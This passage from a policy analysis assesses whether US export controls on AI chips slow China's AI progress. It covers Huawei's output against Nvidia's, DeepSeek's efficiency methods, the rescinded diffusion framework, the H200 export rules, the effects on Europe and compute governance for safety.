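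China already wanted self-reliance in chips before the controls. Beijing set up the Big Fund in 2014, with 139 billion yuan for its first phase. Its Made in China 2025 plan called for China to produce 40% of the chips it used by 2020, and in 2019 the government raised the target to 58%. According to CSIS, self-sufficiency in chips became a matter of national security as well as industrial policy after 2018, once the United States had acted against the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei.

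But China's failure to meet its early targets also supports Hmaidi's argument. In 2020 China made only 16% of the chips it used. The state had provided money and set targets for years without getting close to its goal, so it is plausible that support from private companies was missing.

This evidence is mostly about the 2019 and 2020 sanctions on Huawei. Hubble and much of the change in private companies' attitudes predate the country-wide controls of October 2022. Those controls may have pushed companies further in the same direction, but state funding also grew. The third phase of the Big Fund, announced in 2024, has 340 billion yuan, two-thirds more than the second. No one can say how much of the later progress would have happened anyway.

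Export controls on Nvidia's chips give Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for SMIC to make the chips Huawei sells them.

The first effect is visible in market shares. Jensen Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025, and it expects 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. Hmaidi told the Associated Press in June 2026 that Nvidia "has definitely lost significant ground to Huawei". The 2024 sales figures that Chang and colleagues give for the H20 and Huawei's chips are less reliable, because they are based on a Reuters story from May of that year and so are forecasts at best.

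Beijing is partly responsible for the shift. By the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's sales stalled even though the H200 is much better than the H20. McGuire's explanation that China had refused the H20 as a tactic to get better chips is therefore less convincing than it was.

A larger market share does not mean that Huawei is catching up. McGuire compared the total computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce each year. The following scenario deliberately assumes very high production at Huawei, with twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates of finished chips:

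| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's chip count relative to Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei gains on Nvidia in the number of chips but falls further behind in computing power, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In McGuire's middle scenario, Huawei falls from under 3% to 1%.

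McGuire expected the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, but Peddie reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) that Huawei now plans to release the training version three quarters earlier. Huawei says each generation doubles the computing power of the last. Even if all four million chips in 2027 were 960s instead of 950s, Huawei would reach only about 4% of Nvidia's output, a smaller share than in 2025. Huawei also admits that it cannot meet demand.

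McGuire wants the United States to keep its controls and concludes that they are working. The numbers show that Huawei is far from replacing Nvidia, but Hmaidi could still be right. In the high scenario Huawei's production grows fivefold in two years, and the controls could have contributed to that growth even as Huawei falls further behind Nvidia. The comparison is also with Nvidia's worldwide output, much of which China could not buy anyway. Whether SMIC can keep adding capacity matters more for China's own supply. If the Yuliangsheng machine or a similar one reaches volume production, the tool controls will do much less to limit how many 7 nm chips China can make.

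## Whether control of chips gives control over AI

The case for using chips as a lever over AI has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of these chips.
3. They can deny the chips to a rival.
4. A rival that is short of chips makes slower progress in AI.

The argument fails if any of these is false. But each can be partly true, and most of the disagreement is about the extent to which they are true.

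### How many chips advanced AI needs

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs and cites experts who expect the number to reach the millions by 2030. DeepSeek's claim that it trained R1 on 2,048 H800s seems to contradict this trend.

Chang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's efficiency to a clever combination of existing techniques. One is a "mixture of experts", in which only a few parts of the model process each token (a word or piece of a word), so a very large model needs much less arithmetic. DeepSeek also used a shorter number format in training, reduced the memory the model needs to keep track of earlier text, and wrote its own scheme for passing data between GPUs. That scheme was presumably most useful on the H800, whose links Nvidia had slowed to get under the 2022 threshold.

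Some critics concluded that the controls rest on a false assumption, because labs no longer seem to need large amounts of the best hardware to compete. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* traces this argument to DeepSeek's success. Hmaidi and Chang replied that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs can use them on far more chips. More efficient methods reduce the number of chips a lab needs to reach a given level of performance, but a lab with more chips can still reach a higher one. In July 2025, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi expected the companies with the most chips to keep releasing the best general-purpose models.

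Training is also only part of the demand. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens in use:

Training: 6 × N × D

Use: 2 × N × T

The two are equal when T is three times D. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches this point after processing 45 trillion tokens for its users, and a popular model will process far more. A country with few chips might therefore train an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to many people.

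### Who makes the chips and who can withhold them

There is strong evidence that the United States and its allies control the supply of AI chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, finds that American output of AI chips in 2026, adjusted for performance, is at least 43 times Huawei's. McGuire also finds Huawei far behind. Both argue for strict controls, but other assessments support the same conclusion. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in both semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. It is still true, as Hmaidi and Chang wrote in 2025, that other countries will have to follow US rules until someone else can supply the world with high-end AI chips.

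Denying the chips to China has been harder, because of smuggling, foreign clouds and licensed sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of scenarios from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In these scenarios, the United States would have twelve times as much in 2027, instead of six times, if Washington stopped smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrew the licences for Nvidia's H200. Assuming the American total stays the same, about half of the computing power Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027 depends on routes that Washington could close.

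### What the shortage has done to Chinese AI

The July 2025 report by Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi contains evidence both for and against the premise that a shortage of chips slows AI.

Chinese models had come close to the American ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having volunteers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In March 2025, five of its top 20 models were Chinese, and DeepSeek-R1 was sixth. On SuperCLUE, a benchmark of Chinese-language tasks, R1 came second to OpenAI's o3-mini. But these rankings measure the quality of a model's answers, not how many users it can serve.

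SuperCLUE also tested how well 18 platforms ran DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. On most of them, users waited a long time for answers, and many answers broke off early or never came. The best performers were two US companies, Perplexity and Together AI, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of how much cutting-edge chips matter for running models. This is plausible, but the test took place only weeks after R1 came out, and it can't show whether the poor results came from a lack of chips, bad software or a rush of new users. A follow-up in March left out the US platforms, so it couldn't show whether the difference persisted.

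Some companies gave up training large models. The startup 01.AI said it would build products on DeepSeek's models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it could not afford to develop giant models. Baichuan turned to medical AI. Chang and colleagues list the chip shortage as the first reason for this turn to applications, but they also mention China's traditional strength in building on existing inventions and "AI+", a government programme that promotes AI in manufacturing and other industries. DeepSeek's success was another reason, since training a mediocre model is less useful when a very good one is free to use.

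China is short of good chips in the right places rather than computing hardware in general. According to a figure cited by Chang and colleagues, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources sat idle because companies and local governments had invested wastefully during the boom.

Later evidence confirms that the chip shortage burdens Chinese AI companies. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek's models still generated most of their tokens on Western hardware. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint.

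Yet Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated the two sides "at parity" in AI models. This is an overall judgement rather than a measurement, and it is a little generous to China. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, and American labs have better models that they have not released. Still, a gap of months is small four years after the first country-wide controls. The chip shortage has probably affected how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good their best models are.

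### The plan to ration chips worldwide

The AI diffusion framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to use chips as leverage. It would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy, so that they would have few to spare for China.

Hmaidi and Chang describe three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips without limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy any. About 120 countries in between got quotas, which they could raise by adopting equivalent export controls and checking that chips did not end up in China.

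The framework also required US cloud providers to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and to check their customers more carefully. Foreign data center operators could buy more chips if they joined a verification scheme and shared information.

Hmaidi and Chang compared this to the Cold War, when the United States shared nuclear technology only with countries that accepted its rules. They also saw a problem for Europe, because ten EU members were in the top tier and 17 were not, although the EU is supposed to be a single market. A cloud company with customers in Austria, which had a quota, might prefer to build its data center in Germany, where there was no limit. The quotas were high enough to make little difference at first, but many European governments resented how the United States imposed them.

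They expected the framework to be effective and thought President Trump would keep it because it fitted his "America first" approach. But in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the framework. Chang and colleagues called this a repeal, but Morrison Foerster note that the Bureau formally rescinded most of the framework only on November 19, 2026.

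The forecast about Trump was therefore wrong. Hmaidi and Chang had noticed the protests but underestimated their effect, or overestimated how much the new administration cared about controlling third countries. By July 2025, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi thought Trump still wanted to contain Chinese AI but preferred guidance to industry and bilateral deals, such as those with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, over new regulation.

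Hmaidi and Chang's expectation that the framework would work remains untested, because nobody ever tried it. Its own government dropped it under pressure, which shows a political weakness but not whether quotas would have reduced smuggling. The diagnosis behind the framework has held up rather well. The remote-access rule that finally rescinded the framework in November 2026 also addressed resale through third countries and the use of foreign clouds, two of the gaps that Hmaidi and Chang said the framework was meant to close.

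### US policy since April 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China and said it would normally refuse applications. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi expected this to hinder China's AI industry. Three months later the administration reversed the decision, and major US chip firms agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales in China, according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

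The administration argued that a fixed limit would give the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei could match it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the alternative a "sliding scale", in which the United States allows exports of better chips as Chinese chips improve. Chinese pressure also played a part. Beijing had cut supplies of critical minerals, and Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, notes that Trump lowered tariffs and allowed H20 exports again soon afterwards. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chip sales to getting those supplies back.

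In January 2026 the Bureau went further and allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The sliding scale does not explain this well, since Huawei had nothing as good. Under the new rule the Bureau reviews applications case by case, and sales of each chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates what this allows:

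2 million H200s sold × 85% sold in the US × 50% = 850,000

Including a similar AMD chip, the total is equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s, about twice what CNAS expected Chinese fabs to produce in 2026. The chips must pass through a US testing facility on their way to China, which lets the US government charge a 25% import tariff. CNAS considers the safeguards almost unenforceable, because a Chinese buyer can pass chips on or rent them out, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military.

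*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that H200 sales at the rule's cap would raise China's computing power by more than 250% over the level projected for 2026. This estimate is based on what the rule permits, not on what China has bought.

Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that Nvidia's H200 chips could not enter the country, while the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a March 2026 MERICS comment by Wendy Chang, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent got permission to order about 400,000. Chang calls this a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the leading AI companies still need Nvidia. Few of the chips seem to have arrived. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia did not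 expect meaningful shipments in the near term because the US and Chinese governments were both restricting them.

The H20 ban may have contributed to this reluctance. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, points out that the sudden halt in April 2025 left companies exposed after they had built their systems around the chip. This is a problem for the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent, because customers who have been cut off once will be harder to make dependent again.

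Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the administration. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* describes a bill, backed by Representative Brian Mast, that would require the government to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200. Nvidia and the White House opposed it. By November 2026 the administration had become stricter, at least about chips outside China. Besides the rule on remote access, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

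Hmaidi has published little on these changes. The comment on the H200 is Chang's alone. None of Hmaidi's titles listed on MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page up to July 2026 concerns the H20, the H200 or the latest US bills. Hmaidi's published assessment of the chip controls effectively ends in July 2025, apart from the remark to the Associated Press about Nvidia losing ground to Huawei. Hmaidi's later writing is more about what the conflict means for Europe.

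### What it costs Europe

China can also withhold things that others need. Between August 2023 and April 2025 it phased in controls on critical minerals, and Teer stresses that they reduced supplies to most countries, not only the United States. In *Trump-Xi trade truce gives Europe one last chance to finally de-risk*, Hmaidi lists some of the damage: the German adhesives maker Henkel could not deliver some products to carmakers, and Bosch cut production when China stopped exports of chips from Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner.

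The truce of late 2025 brought relief, but Hmaidi warned that China had only suspended its newest controls for a year. Hmaidi wanted Europe to use that time to find other suppliers, build stocks and guarantee minimum prices for rare earths from outside China. The episode also made US controls harder to expand. Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule under the truce, and a European diplomat told the German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* (2025) that China had "established a powerful deterrent" against new American measures.

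The AI boom may make Europe more dependent on China. In MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* (June 2026), Hmaidi explains that South Korean and American companies are moving production to profitable memory for AI chips. This leaves Chinese suppliers the market for ordinary memory, which European carmakers and machine builders need. Hmaidi advises European companies to stockpile and to keep using some Western chips even when Chinese ones are cheaper.

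The Netherlands has a more direct conflict with Washington. The proposed MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would further restrict what Dutch chip companies can do in China. The Dutch government protested, and in June 2026 companies in the industry joined a delegation to China (Xu, 2026, *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs*). The United States needs Dutch cooperation because ASML's lithography machines are one of the main things China cannot yet replace.

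Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi warn that buying Chinese AI chips may expose Europe to security risks or even breach US export controls. They advise Europe to concentrate on its strengths, such as chipmaking equipment and industrial data for specialised AI, rather than copy China's attempt to make everything itself.

### How much time a lead in computing power buys

McGuire and CNAS want strong controls because the United States has a large lead in computing power, which they think it should not sell off. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting leadership, so the United States should combine targeted restrictions with investment in its own innovation. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* is more critical, finding that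 the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and that Chinese self-reliance has clearly accelerated. Hmaidi makes a similar argument about Huawei.

A rough calculation shows why a big lead in chips may translate into a modest lead in time. CNAS puts the historical growth of US computing power at about threefold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes:

ln 6 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years

A country with a sixth of America's computing power thus has about as much as America had 20 months earlier. With a twelfth, it is about 27 months behind. Doubling the gap adds less than eight months to the delay, and efficient methods like DeepSeek's can shorten it. This calculation oversimplifies by treating each country as a single lab, but it helps explain how Chinese models can be only months behind with far fewer chips.

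Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that China's own production will matter more and more. In the first, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States has:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, strong growth |
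|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement makes an enormous difference if Chinese chipmaking stays weak, and a much smaller one if it grows strongly. Hmaidi argues that restrictions encourage self-reliance. If strict controls turned weak growth into strong growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the deals with weak growth. Even in this extreme case, the benefit of strictness would only be cancelled out by 2030, and the United States would have had a larger lead until then. After 2030, though, China would have a stronger chip industry than under the deals. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

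The value of a few years' lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A short lead might become decisive if AI systems can soon develop their successors without human help. If progress stays gradual, a delay of a year or two matters less, and the long-term drawback of pushing China towards self-reliance matters more.

### Slowing a rival and making AI safer

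Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling who can obtain large amounts of computing power. It can be used to hold back a rival, as with the US controls, or to make AI safer, for instance by requiring labs to report large training runs or slow them down. Hmaidi's three main texts are about holding back a rival, so any lesson for safety is an inference.

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls link the two purposes by arguing that the United States can slow its most advanced AI development for safety reasons only if China slows down too. On this view, chip controls give the United States time to develop AI more cautiously. But that time improves safety only if American labs actually slow down, which the export controls don't require.

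China's experience also suggests difficulties for safety rules. Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the US thresholds, and AI labs could likewise keep their training runs just below a threshold. DeepSeek showed that the computing power needed for a given ability can fall quickly, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek does, anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it. The diffusion framework included a control on the parameters of some advanced models, but the Bureau rescinded that control, along with most of the framework, in November 2026.

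Hmaidi's most relevant point may be that Chinese companies hide their progress for fear of US restrictions. A safety regime would need companies to disclose what they are doing, so it would have to give them a reason to. The diffusion framework, which never took effect, would have done something similar by offering more chips to data center operators that shared information. An agreement with China would be even harder, because Beijing would have to reveal where its advanced chips are and has a strong reason not to while Washington is trying to take them away.
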